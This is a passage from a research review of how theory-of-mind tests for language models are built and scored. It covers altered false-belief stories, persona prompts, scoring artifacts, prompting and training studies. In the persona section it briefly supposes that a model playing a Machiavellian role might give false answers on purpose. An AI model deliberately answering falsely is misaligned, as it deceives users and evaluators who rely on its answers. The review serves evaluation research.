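De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more robust but does not give them a new ability. On this reading, the non-thinking model can already solve such stories but is easily misled, and thinking makes it more likely to reach the correct answer. The Jake story fits this reading, since a one-word question was enough to produce the correct answer. In the reasoning summaries, Claude also separates what different characters believe without being prompted to.

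They take the idea from Yang Yue and colleagues, who studied reinforcement learning, the training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Yue and colleagues found that this training makes a model answer correctly more reliably, but only on problems the original model could already solve given enough attempts.

De Haan and colleagues did not run that test on theory-of-mind questions. The version of Claude from before reinforcement learning is not public, and turning thinking off does not recover it. The researchers suggest comparing R1 with the model it was trained from and counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. But if a question has two possible answers, a model guessing at random would get at least one of ten attempts right 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The test would therefore need open-ended questions or a check of the reasoning behind each correct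 answer.

They also cite Kim and colleagues' results on FANToM's full question sets, where inconsistent answers lower a model's score. R1 did far better than GPT-4o, which scored 11.1% with a plain question. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o.

Other results are evidence against a general gain in robustness. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often did no better than ordinary ones on standard test sets. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions learned quirks of its training data, and that its skill did not transfer even to new formats of the same task. Large models that learned to reason mainly from mathematics and code may behave differently, but reinforcement learning alone evidently does not guarantee robustness.

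De Haan's 2025 bachelor thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, supervised by van der Putten and van Duijn, had already examined the same question. The thesis and the 2026 paper come from the same group, so they shouldn't count as independent findings. The case for the robustness reading rests mainly on one model and a handful of stories. The reading is plausible for Claude, but the experiments can't rule out that thinking adds a new ability.

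### Are the alterations fair?

A failure on an altered story counts against a model only if the intended answer is clearly right, and sometimes it isn't. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds popcorn or chocolate. The sensible answer is that she doesn't know, but Ullman compared only the probabilities of the two foods. In De Haan and colleagues' version, a driver who can't read reaches a sign for Leiden and Amsterdam, and the model is asked which way he will turn. GPT-5 got no points for that question.

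The wording of the questions also causes problems. One true-or-false question about the trusted friend is whether Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box. R1 treated his delight as a fact given in the story and switched between explanations for it.

The flower stories are open to a similar objection. Both keep the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and neither says that he looks around. An answer that fits the moment when Adu walks in could therefore be defended. Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, by contrast, says that John looks around the room. Ullman also reports that GPT-3.5 failed the story with transparent containers even when John looked around carefully, but De Haan and colleagues did not test their models on such a version.

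De Haan and colleagues defend the models differently. They argue that people picture the scene and notice at once that the flower is in plain view, while a language model has to work this out from words. Ullman also allows that the failure on "on" and "in" may be a problem with understanding scenes or spatial relations. But a lack of visual imagination can't be the whole explanation, because Claude with thinking, R1 and GPT-5 all got full marks on the see-through shoe box. That story states that you can see what is inside, whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer that the flower is visible.

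Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested which inference the models were missing. They used 14 stories about a transparent container with a misleading label, in which a character reads the label and is delighted. The model had to say which of two foods she loves eating. Pi and colleagues then added one missing step at a time and sampled 20 answers to each story.

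| Version of the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 initially scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was following the label rather than answering at random. The last version shows that GPT-4 could disregard the label once the story stated that the character recognized the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns, because the added sentence did not make the story more like the standard one. With the same sentence added, GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

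Adding to the story that anyone can see inside the container made no difference, but adding information about the character helped, first that she looked and then that she recognized what she saw. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute the failure to a gap in the models' knowledge of the physical world, because a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The experiment is evidence against this explanation, since the sentence about the container supplied that knowledge. Inferring what someone knows from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind, so the failure still counts against GPT-4, as Pi and colleagues partly concede.

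They also mention that people did relatively poorly on the transparent-container version in a study by James Strachan and colleagues. Nickel and colleagues have no human scores for their altered stories, so it is hard to tell a model's weakness from a badly written question.

These objections mostly don't apply to one of Ullman's alterations, which asks where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is. The question has a clear answer and doesn't require picturing the scene. GPT-3.5 failed it in 2023. In Nickel and colleagues' data, questions about another character's belief had the highest average score of the ten types with a plain prompt, and Llama 3 got 93% of them right with or without chain of thought. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a story of this kind but report no scores for it.

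## Changes of wording, persona and scoring that should not matter

Researchers can alter a story so that its right answer changes, while keeping the prompt the same. They can also keep the story and its right answer, and change something that should make no difference, such as the wording of the instruction or the way a program reads the reply. A model's prompt spread is the gap between its highest and lowest scores on the same questions under different prompts.

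The meaning of a large spread in scores depends on how the prompts differ. A perspective-taking prompt is supposed to help, so a higher score is expected. But numbering the answer options instead of lettering them doesn't help a model work out what Sally believes, so if that changes the score, part of the score reflects the format. Some changes, such as adding a persona, are hard to classify.

### Personas

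Developers often tell a model to play a role. Tan, Yeo and colleagues measured how this affects scores on FANToM in *PHAnToM* (2024, published at ICWSM in 2025). Before each conversation, they told the model to imagine being someone who fits one of eight descriptions. Five covered the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and three covered the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

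There were three kinds of question. Information access questions were about whether a character has a piece of information, and answerability questions were about whether the character can answer a question about it. Both kinds take a yes or no answer. Belief questions have two answer options. The table gives the lowest and highest change, in points, that the eight personas caused compared with no persona.

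| Model | Information access | Answerability | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +2.1 to +8.3 | −33.0 to +3.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.3 to 0.0 | −9.1 to +6.6 | −1.9 to +3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.6 to +5.0 | −6.7 to −1.7 | +0.1 to +6.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | −4.5 to −0.6 | −1.2 to +1.7 | −1.4 to +0.5 |
| Falcon 7B | −0.2 to +1.3 | −0.3 to +1.8 | 0.0 to +0.1 |

The largest effect by far is on Llama 2, whose answerability score fell by 33 points (from 54.6 to 21.6) with the Machiavellian persona, by 28 with psychopathy and by 22 with narcissism.

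The yes/no scores, including Llama 2's 21.6, are weighted F1 scores, not percentages of questions answered correctly. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no" according to how often each is the correct answer. If a model gives the same answer to every question, and that answer is right for a share *p* of them, its weighted F1 is 2*p*²/(1 + *p*). This is 33% when *p* is one half, and 21.6% when *p* is about 39%. The persona may therefore have led Llama 2 to give one answer almost every time.

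The Machiavellian description may also have changed the task, because it includes lying to people and hiding things from them. A model that plays the part well might give false answers on purpose. The openness and extraversion descriptions contain nothing like this, and they changed no score by more than 3.1 points.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, the psychopathy and Machiavellianism personas each raised the information-access scores of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and the belief scores of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that both traits lower theory-of-mind scores on all three tasks, which is what one might expect from research on people. The higher belief scores are not a sign of better understanding. GPT-3.5's score rose from 9.6% to 15.8%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that made its choices more random would have raised it.

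Falcon's belief score was the most stable, at 47.5% or 47.6% under every persona, but this doesn't necessarily make it robust. A model that always picked the same option, whatever the conversation, could produce the same result.

The exact wording of the personas seems to matter little. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral another team's descriptions of the Big Five traits, no score changed by more than 1.6 points. They did not test a neutral text of similar length, so their results can't separate the effect of a personality from the effect of a long paragraph before the conversation.

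Differences between research teams were sometimes larger than the effects of the personas. In Tan and colleagues' runs, Mistral scored 15.1% on FANToM's belief questions without a persona and between 13.2% and 18.9% across the eight personas. The same version of the model had scored 27.6% for Kim and colleagues, who built the test. One possible reason for the gap is that the teams used different versions of FANToM's conversations, which come in short and full forms.

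All five models date from 2023. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), a study of knowledge tests, also found that the effect of role-playing differs between models, subjects and languages, so the effect remains unpredictable in newer models.

### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, general facts and stories, using 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in wording, option labels and the form of reply they requested.

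Hua and colleagues then scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options. For benchmarks with open questions, it extracted the model's answer and matched it against the correct one. In the other method, a second model received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

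On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which must be a slip. With 12 templates and that standard deviation, the range can't exceed about 2.5 points.)

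A low of 25% is chance level with four options, but a model that can answer the questions correctly could also score this low. One of the templates asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". If the program reads the probabilities of the option letters immediately after the prompt, where the model is about to write "I", they may have little to do with the answer it eventually gives.

Rigid scoring also made the ranking of models depend more on the template. A rank correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of those four models still depended a good deal on the template.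 On the mathematics benchmark it was 0.96 with either method, because the matching program there recognizes equivalent expressions.

An average score can stay stable even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict changed at least once for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but they don't cancel in the same way in FANToM's all-or-nothing scores.

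None of the six benchmarks tests theory of mind, but the finding about format should still apply, since theory-of-mind tests use the same lettered options and matching programs. It may even be relevant to the persona results, because Hua and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B and found that using the judge cut the standard deviation of its scores across prompts from 14 points to 2. But they only reworded and reformatted the prompts, so their results don't apply to prompts that change how a model reasons.

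The judge also agreed least with the human markers on NarrativeQA, which asks for free-text answers about stories and is the closest of the six benchmarks to theory of mind. Agreement there was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.86 on the other five. The human markers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.69), which suggests that answers about stories are harder to mark.

When a language model judges the answers, its verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that instructions meant to be equivalent lead judges to systematically different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this with 880 items, each under two phrasings of the judging instruction, and points out that a judge can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Researchers have to measure that variation before they attribute differences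 to the wording.

Scores also depend on which model wrote the reference answers. *OmniToM* (2026) scores models' accounts of what characters believe against references written by another model. When the study replaced references from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with references from Mistral Large and kept the same judge, every score rose by 1.6 to 7.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemma 3 27B by 3.6 points with the Claude references but trailed it by 0.4 with the Mistral references. The 0.4-point gap is small enough to be chance, but Gemini's clear lead disappeared without any change in either model's answers.

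Some researchers do not accept that prompt sensitivity is mostly a scoring problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that still find large effects, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B. Hua and colleagues' objection applies to any of those studies that used rigid scoring.

### Factual questions and opinion questions

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models' individual answers stay the same when the prompt changes. It compared three sets of factual questions with three surveys of political opinions and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It defined consistency as the share of prompt variants on which a model gives its most common answer to a question.

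| Change to the prompt | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Different option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Different layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Different order of options | 48.5% | 32.8% |

Across all seven kinds of change that they tried, consistency averaged 84.9% on the factual questions and 78.7% on the opinion questions.

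The figures for option order are hard to believe. A model gives its most common answer at least as often as the correct one, so its average consistency can't be lower than its average accuracy. A consistency of 48.5% would mean that the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right once the options were shuffled. One of the three factual sets was ARC, and Hua and colleagues' four small open models averaged 83% to 90% on its harder part when a judge scored their answers.

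Kamal and colleagues may have used much weaker models, since they don't give exact versions. More likely, their program compared the answer letters instead of the options they stood for. A model that keeps choosing the same option would then look inconsistent, because the option's letter changes with the order. They describe converting substitute labels back to the original letters, but they don't describe a similar step for shuffled options. Without the option-order results, the averages are 91.0% and 86.3%, so the opinion questions are still less stable, by about 5 points instead of 6.

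The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues measured average scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Both studies also suggest that how the answers are presented matters more than wording.

The "belief-style" questions in the title of Kamal and colleagues' paper ask for the model's own opinions, not for what a character believes. A question about where Sally will look has a fixed answer, so it should behave more like a factual question. Questions about a character's most natural reaction, as in SocialIQa and parts of ToMBench, depend more on judgement and may be less stable. Neither study tested this.

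There is also little evidence about reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues describe them as more robust to prompt variations, but the researchers varied the stories, not the wording of the prompts.

### Comparing probabilities instead of reading answers

A researcher can also test a model by its next-word probabilities, without having it write anything. The story ends in an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "box" and "basket". Ullman tested GPT-3.5 in a similar way.

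Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used this readout on 41 open-weight models. They had 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, or 192 passages. Each is a false-belief or true-belief story like Sally's, in which an object moves from a start location to an end location. For each passage they computed

log odds = log *p*(start) − log *p*(end).

Positive log odds mean the model favours the start location, which is the correct answer in a false-belief story. A model counted as sensitive to the character's knowledge if its log odds differed reliably between the two kinds of story. By this standard, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive.

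Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Suppose a model gives "box", the start location, a probability of 2% and "basket" 8% when John was absent, and 1% and 12% when he was present. The log odds of "box" against "basket" are −1.4 in the first case and −2.5 in the second, so the model has responded to what John knows. But it favours "basket" both times, which is correct only when John was present, so its accuracy is 50%. The best of the 41 models reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, while people scored 82.7%.

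The 34% share also depends on which models were sampled. Many were small, and accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in size. Trott and colleagues separately tested seven larger models. All seven were sensitive, but their accuracy was only 58% to 73%.

This readout works on models that have had no training in following instructions, it detects small shifts, and a model can't refuse, hedge or use the wrong format. But it considers only two words. In the example above, the two locations together have a probability of 10% to 13%, and the readout ignores all other continuations, which might include "John doesn't know". The model also can't reason before it answers, so the result doesn't show what it would do with a chain of thought.

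Trott and colleagues also rephrased the task as a question for the 21 models that had been trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best single score still came from the unfinished sentences. Even in the question version, they compared the probabilities of the two locations after the words "David thinks the wine is in the", so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of letting a model write its own answer. Other changes to the answer format can matter more. When Gong and colleagues removed HiToM's answer options, R1's score rose by 14 points.

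One of their findings makes it harder to say which changes of wording should not matter, because people responded to the change much as the models did. Half of the passages ended with a phrase like "John thinks the book is in the", and half with one like "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models named the start location more often after "thinks", and the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks" hints that John may be wrong. Using "thinks" would raise the score on a test made up only of false-belief questions and lower it on true-belief controls.

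### Three prompts for a coordination game

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompt in a game played by two copies of the same model. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win if they pick the same one without communicating. Such a word is a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because each expects the other to make it.

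Every prompt states whether the tailor and the surgeon each know the other's profession, and the expected word depends on this. If both know, it is "stitches", which fits both professions. If only the tailor knows, it is "scalpel". If neither knows, it is "bicycle", which favours neither profession.

Rocca and colleagues used three versions of the final instruction. Two were general-purpose, one asking only for a choice and the other asking the model to think step by step first. The third was a perspective-taking prompt that asked the model to think about what the other player would do, given what each player knows about the other.

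The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the expected word in nearly every game under all three prompts, as long as at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, most of the 14 models scored between 10% and 30% with the perspective-taking prompt and failed almost completely with the other two, and even Gemini struggled without the perspective-taking prompt. Across all the conditions, the prompts had no consistent effect.

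Each combination of model, condition and prompt had only ten games, so 10% to 30% means one to three successes. Two players who chose at random would both pick the expected word in 6% of games.

The scoring rule also matters. If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions and both pick "scalpel", they win under the rules in their prompt. Rocca and colleagues record this separately as a match on an unexpected word, since it may be an accident. Prompts that asked for reasoning tended to reduce such matches, and only sometimes produced more matches on the expected word. Asking for reasoning can therefore look harmful if every match counts, but neutral or helpful if only matches on the expected word count.

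### One answer under three scoring rules

The choice of scoring rule can affect results most when answers are free text. On FANToM, Kim and colleagues convert each free-text belief answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and count it as correct if it lies closer to the character's view than to the full facts. This rule marks every answer right or wrong, even one that takes no side.

Noncommittal answers are common. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a story in which Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 replied that this was unclear from the story, which counted as wrong. Of 349 replies to questions of this kind, only two said the speaker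 did know. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

Llama 2 70B had beaten people on the original questions about whether the speaker knew, where the correct answer was always no. In a follow-up, Strachan and colleagues added stories implying that the speaker did know and others implying nothing either way. GPT-4's answers differed reliably between these two kinds of story, but Llama's did not. The original scoring rule had favoured a model that tended to say "didn't know" over one that was cautious.

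Suppose a model replies, "The story doesn't say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, but she probably didn't." A program that searches for "yes" or "no" finds neither, records the reply as inconclusive and leaves it out of the score. A marker who accepts only a definite "no" counts it as wrong. A judge who asks which explanation the reply supports counts it as correct.

Suppose the test has 100 questions like this one, and the correct answer to each is "no". Model A answers "no" to 60 and "yes" to 10, and gives the hedged reply to 30. A new prompt turns 20 of the hedged replies into "no". Model B never hedges, and answers "no" to 75 and "yes" to 25.

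| Scoring rule | Verdict on the hedged reply | Model A | Model A, new prompt | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a definite "no" counts | Wrong | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Leave out replies without "yes" or "no" | Inconclusive | 86% | 89% | 75% |
| Credit the explanation the reply favours | Correct | 90% | 90% | 75% |

Model A's replies to the original prompt score 60% under the strict rule, 86% if inconclusive replies are dropped, and 90% if the judge credits the explanation a reply favours. The new prompt adds 20 points under the first rule, 3 under the second and none under the third. With the original prompt, Model B scores 15 points higher than Model A under the strict rule but lower under the other two.

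## When a prompt reveals an ability and when it does part of the task

When Wilf and colleagues had GPT-4 list what a character knew before it answered, its score on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 25.5% to 87.75%. A gain like this could mean that GPT-4 could already work out what the character believed but didn't show it when asked the plain question, or that the prompt did part of the task that the test was meant to measure.

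The argument for the hidden-ability reading runs:

1. A plain question makes demands that have nothing to do with theory of mind, such as guessing what the evaluator wants or answering with no room to work.
2. The new prompt removes some of these demands and leaves all the reasoning about the character to the model.
3. The model then answers correctly.
4. So it had the ability before, and the plain score understated it.

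The argument for the supplied-step reading runs:

1. A false-belief question takes several steps to answer, and the test is meant to measure whether a model takes all of them.
2. The new prompt takes at least one of these steps for the model.
3. So the higher score measures only the steps that remain, and it isn't evidence of the whole ability.

Which argument applies depends on what the prompt contributes. To answer the Sally question unaided, a model has to notice that the answer depends on what Sally knows, work out which events she saw, infer where she thinks the ball is, and give that location instead of the actual one.

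| Prompt | What it supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | Room to work, but nothing about minds | Everything |
| A solved false-belief story with its reasoning | The fact that knowledge matters, and the rule that people don't know about events they missed | Decide whether the rule fits, and apply it |
| "What does Sally know?" | The fact that knowledge matters | Work out what she saw, infer her belief and answer from it |
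| A story already filtered by a person | The list of events she knows, with the ball's actual location removed | Find the ball's location in the remaining text |

The two ends of the table are easy to judge. "Think step by step" supplies none of the reasoning about Sally, so any that appears comes from the model. The filtered story leaves almost nothing to measure on a first-order question, because "Where is the ball?" now has the same answer as "Where will Sally look?" A model with no grasp of belief could pass, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's 96% on such stories is weak evidence that it tracks beliefs.

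It is hard to say whether adding "What does Sally know?" to a prompt reveals an ability or does part of the task. In ordinary life nobody points out that another person's knowledge matters, and noticing it is arguably much of the skill. But the plain question already asks about Sally. A model that treats it as a question about the ball may have misread it, which is a failure of language understanding more than of social reasoning.

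### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to language models. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in poor light. The light affects his performance but not his competence, and they think prompts affect models in much the same way.

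Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success under one prompt doesn't show that a model has an ability, because the success could be a coincidence. A model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding anything. They propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" here doesn't require intentions, only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. One test is to change the input. The output should change if 23 becomes 24, and stay the same if "plus" replaces the plus sign.

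The relevant details in a Sally story include whether she leaves the room, but not her name. On first-order ToMi questions with the plain prompt, GPT-4 almost always named the object's actual location. By Harding and Sharadin's test, it wasn't trying to say what the character believed, so its low false-belief score isn't evidence that it lacked the ability. With SimToM, its answers reliably depended on what the character had seen, so GPT-4 had the ability by their definition.

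They reach that verdict partly because they treat anything that gets a model to attempt the task as a background condition, so a failure to notice that Sally's knowledge matters can never count against the model. This is harmless for arithmetic, where nobody thinks recognizing a sum is the hard part. But it assumes that noticing when someone's knowledge matters isn't part of theory of mind, which is disputed.

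The human-filtered story also passes the behavioural test. If Sally stays in the room, the annotator keeps the sentence about Anne moving the ball, and the model's answer changes as it should, but only because a person responded to the relevant detail. Harding and Sharadin want to exclude prompts that let a model succeed by repeating what it was given. But in a correctly filtered first-order story, repeating the ball's location and stating Sally's belief always produce the same answer, so no change to the story can separate them. They also suggest treating a model and the apparatus around it as a new model when the apparatus becomes complex enough, which handles this case better. By that reasoning, the ability belongs to GPT-3.5-Turbo and the annotator together.

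Harding and Sharadin also think that worked examples get a model to try a task, while chain of thought only makes the model more likely to succeed once it is trying. But on ToMi, chain of thought changed how often models answered with the object's actual location, so it can also affect which question a model is in effect answering.

Shapira and colleagues accept that the most effective prompt may reveal a latent ability, but they argue that a model with theory of mind should do well however the evaluator asks. This stricter standard guards against prompts that do part of the task for the model. Taken literally, it would also wrongly count trouble with an answer format as a lack of theory of mind.

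The right standard depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. Harding and Sharadin distinguish general ability from ability in the setting where people will use the model. If the question is whether a chatbot will take into account what a user's colleague doesn't know, the relevant prompts are the ones users write, and few will include "What does my colleague know?"

### Task demands in models and children

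In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow the concept of task demands from child psychology, which makes it possible to test the idea that a low score hides an ability. A task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems changes its task demands, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

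Hu and Frank gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form. In one comparison, the more demanding form required a model to write the next digits in a pattern, while the less demanding form only required it to give the right digits a higher probability than the other options. Models generally scored higher on the less demanding form. The gap was reliably larger in smaller models for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested copies of one model saved during training, and the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier in training.

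They didn't test theory of mind or chain of thought, but their results suggest that if a prompt works by removing demands, weaker models should gain the most from it. SimToM shows the opposite on ToMi's false-belief questions, where GPT-4 gained 62 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 14. But a prompt can also add demands, so this doesn't refute the hidden-ability reading. A model has to follow the instruction to list what Sally knows and then use its own list, and a weak model may be unable to do either.

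Psychologists have argued about a similar question in children for decades. Children typically pass the standard false-belief test at 4 to 4½ years, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*. Younger children fail, either because they don't yet understand false beliefs or because they do but something else about the test makes them fail.

In 1991, Siegal and Beattie asked children where the character will look *first*, instead of just where the character will look, and young children did better. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* lists other changes that helped, such as letting children hide the object themselves to trick the character, or reducing the demands on self-control, attention and language. When the paper's own experiment removed the "curse of knowledge" (the difficulty of setting aside what you know), young children passed as often as older ones.

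The word "first" may have an effect because the plain question is ambiguous. A child could take it to mean where Sally has to look to find her marble. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* that children under 4 see the adult as a teacher and look for the purpose behind the question, so they had a robot ask it instead.

But "first" may also hint that Sally will have to look in a second place, and therefore that her first choice is wrong. A child could pick the empty container on that basis without considering what Sally believes. A true-belief control is the remedy here, as it is for language models.

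Some researchers don't ask children a question and instead record where they look while waiting for the character to act. If the demands of answering were the only obstacle, even very young children should do well on these tests, but the results are mixed. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place that matched the actor's false belief, which is not reliably different from chance. The children in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* showed no reliable preference in either of two false-belief conditions. They did look longer at the object's last location in a true-belief condition, but that requires no understanding of belief. By contrast, *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* reports that processing demands affect 3-year-olds' performance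 even when nobody asks them a direct question, which supports the view that the standard test hides an early ability.

The comparison with models is imperfect because a child has to remember the story, whereas a model has it in the prompt. Hu and Frank also say it is unclear what corresponds to memory, attention or self-control in a model. The child studies are still useful because they show that people can agree on the results and disagree about which demands are irrelevant. Filtering the story removes a distraction if ignoring the marble's real location is a burden on self-control that a fair test should reduce, but it removes the test itself if ignoring that location is what makes the question about belief.

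### What training can show

Training experiments offer more control than prompting, because researchers can choose which kinds of question a model practises and test it on others.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on first-order questions and tested it on second-order ones. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its own reasoning and received a reward for a correct answer in the right format. They trained another on the correct answers alone. The test sets were ToMATO and OpenToM.

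| Training | OpenToM, second-order | ToMATO, second-order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| First-order answers only | 65.3% | 81.7% |
| First-order questions, reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 84.8% |

Reinforcement learning brought the OpenToM score to 87.7% when the training also included second-order questions. Training on first-order questions alone produced about two thirds of the gain from training on both (28.7 of 42 points). The share was similar when the model was trained only on answers (19.7 of 31.7 points), so much of the transfer doesn't depend on written reasoning.

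This is moderate evidence for the hidden-ability reading. Nobody showed the model how to nest one belief inside another, so it must either have already had some way to do this or have found a way to answer without it. For example, it could ignore the outer belief, which works whenever the first- and second-order answers are the same. Zhong and colleagues found that about half of the trained model's genuine mistakes came from following the wrong character or object, for example by treating a second-order question as first-order. Scoring only the questions on which the two answers differ would show how much of the transfer remains when this shortcut fails.

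Reinforcement learning also generalized better than training on answers alone. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the model's score from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM, another set of stories. Training on answers alone lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. When Zhong and colleagues changed OpenToM stories so that the correct answer flipped, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike", the model trained by reinforcement learning lost 8 points and the one trained on answers lost 17.

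Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on ExploreToM stories and on HiToM-style questions up to the third order, then tested them on fourth-order questions. Training on answers alone matched or outperformed reinforcement learning. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 94.0%, compared with 82.8% for reinforcement learning. Even a model with half a billion parameters reached 88.2% after training on answers alone.

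Reinforcement learning raised the smaller models' scores but reduced their reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2% while its responses became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these test sets without explicitly reasoning about mental states.

Zhong and colleagues found a rule that would explain this. The rule for HiToM is to ignore the nesting and name the place where the object was when the outermost character left. It gives the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. A model that learned it from third-order questions could use it unchanged on fourth-order ones. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues' best model after reinforcement learning scored 94.5% on fourth-order questions but only 84.5% on the original HiToM, which mixes all orders and should be easier.

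Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight test sets they checked: HiToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to about 95%, while its HiToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. A learned shortcut would produce a large gain on one test set and a loss on a similar one.

In one experiment, researchers removed the final answer from a trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model along with the question. The untrained model's OpenToM score rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. This is less impressive as a prompting result than it looks, because the prompt clearly supplied part of the task: the reasoning came from a model that could already answer 89% of the questions.

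Even a genuine gain from training is only indirect evidence about the original model. Harding and Sharadin treat a trained model as a different model, though they allow that if very little training is enough, the ability was probably there before. Lu and colleagues trained on 3,200 labelled questions, which is little compared with a model's original training but plenty for learning a simple rule.

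### Inferring a belief and using it

A model can also infer a mental state correctly but not use it. Yuling Gu and colleagues found that models could answer questions about what characters believed but had trouble predicting or judging the characters' actions. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) tried to close this gap by having models write an if-then rule before they answered. In the oat-milk story, the rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

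The table gives average accuracy for five Qwen2.5 models on HiToM, ToMi, BigToM and OpenToM.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.5% |
| Prompt that asks for a rule | 52.4% |
| Training on answers | 66.7% |
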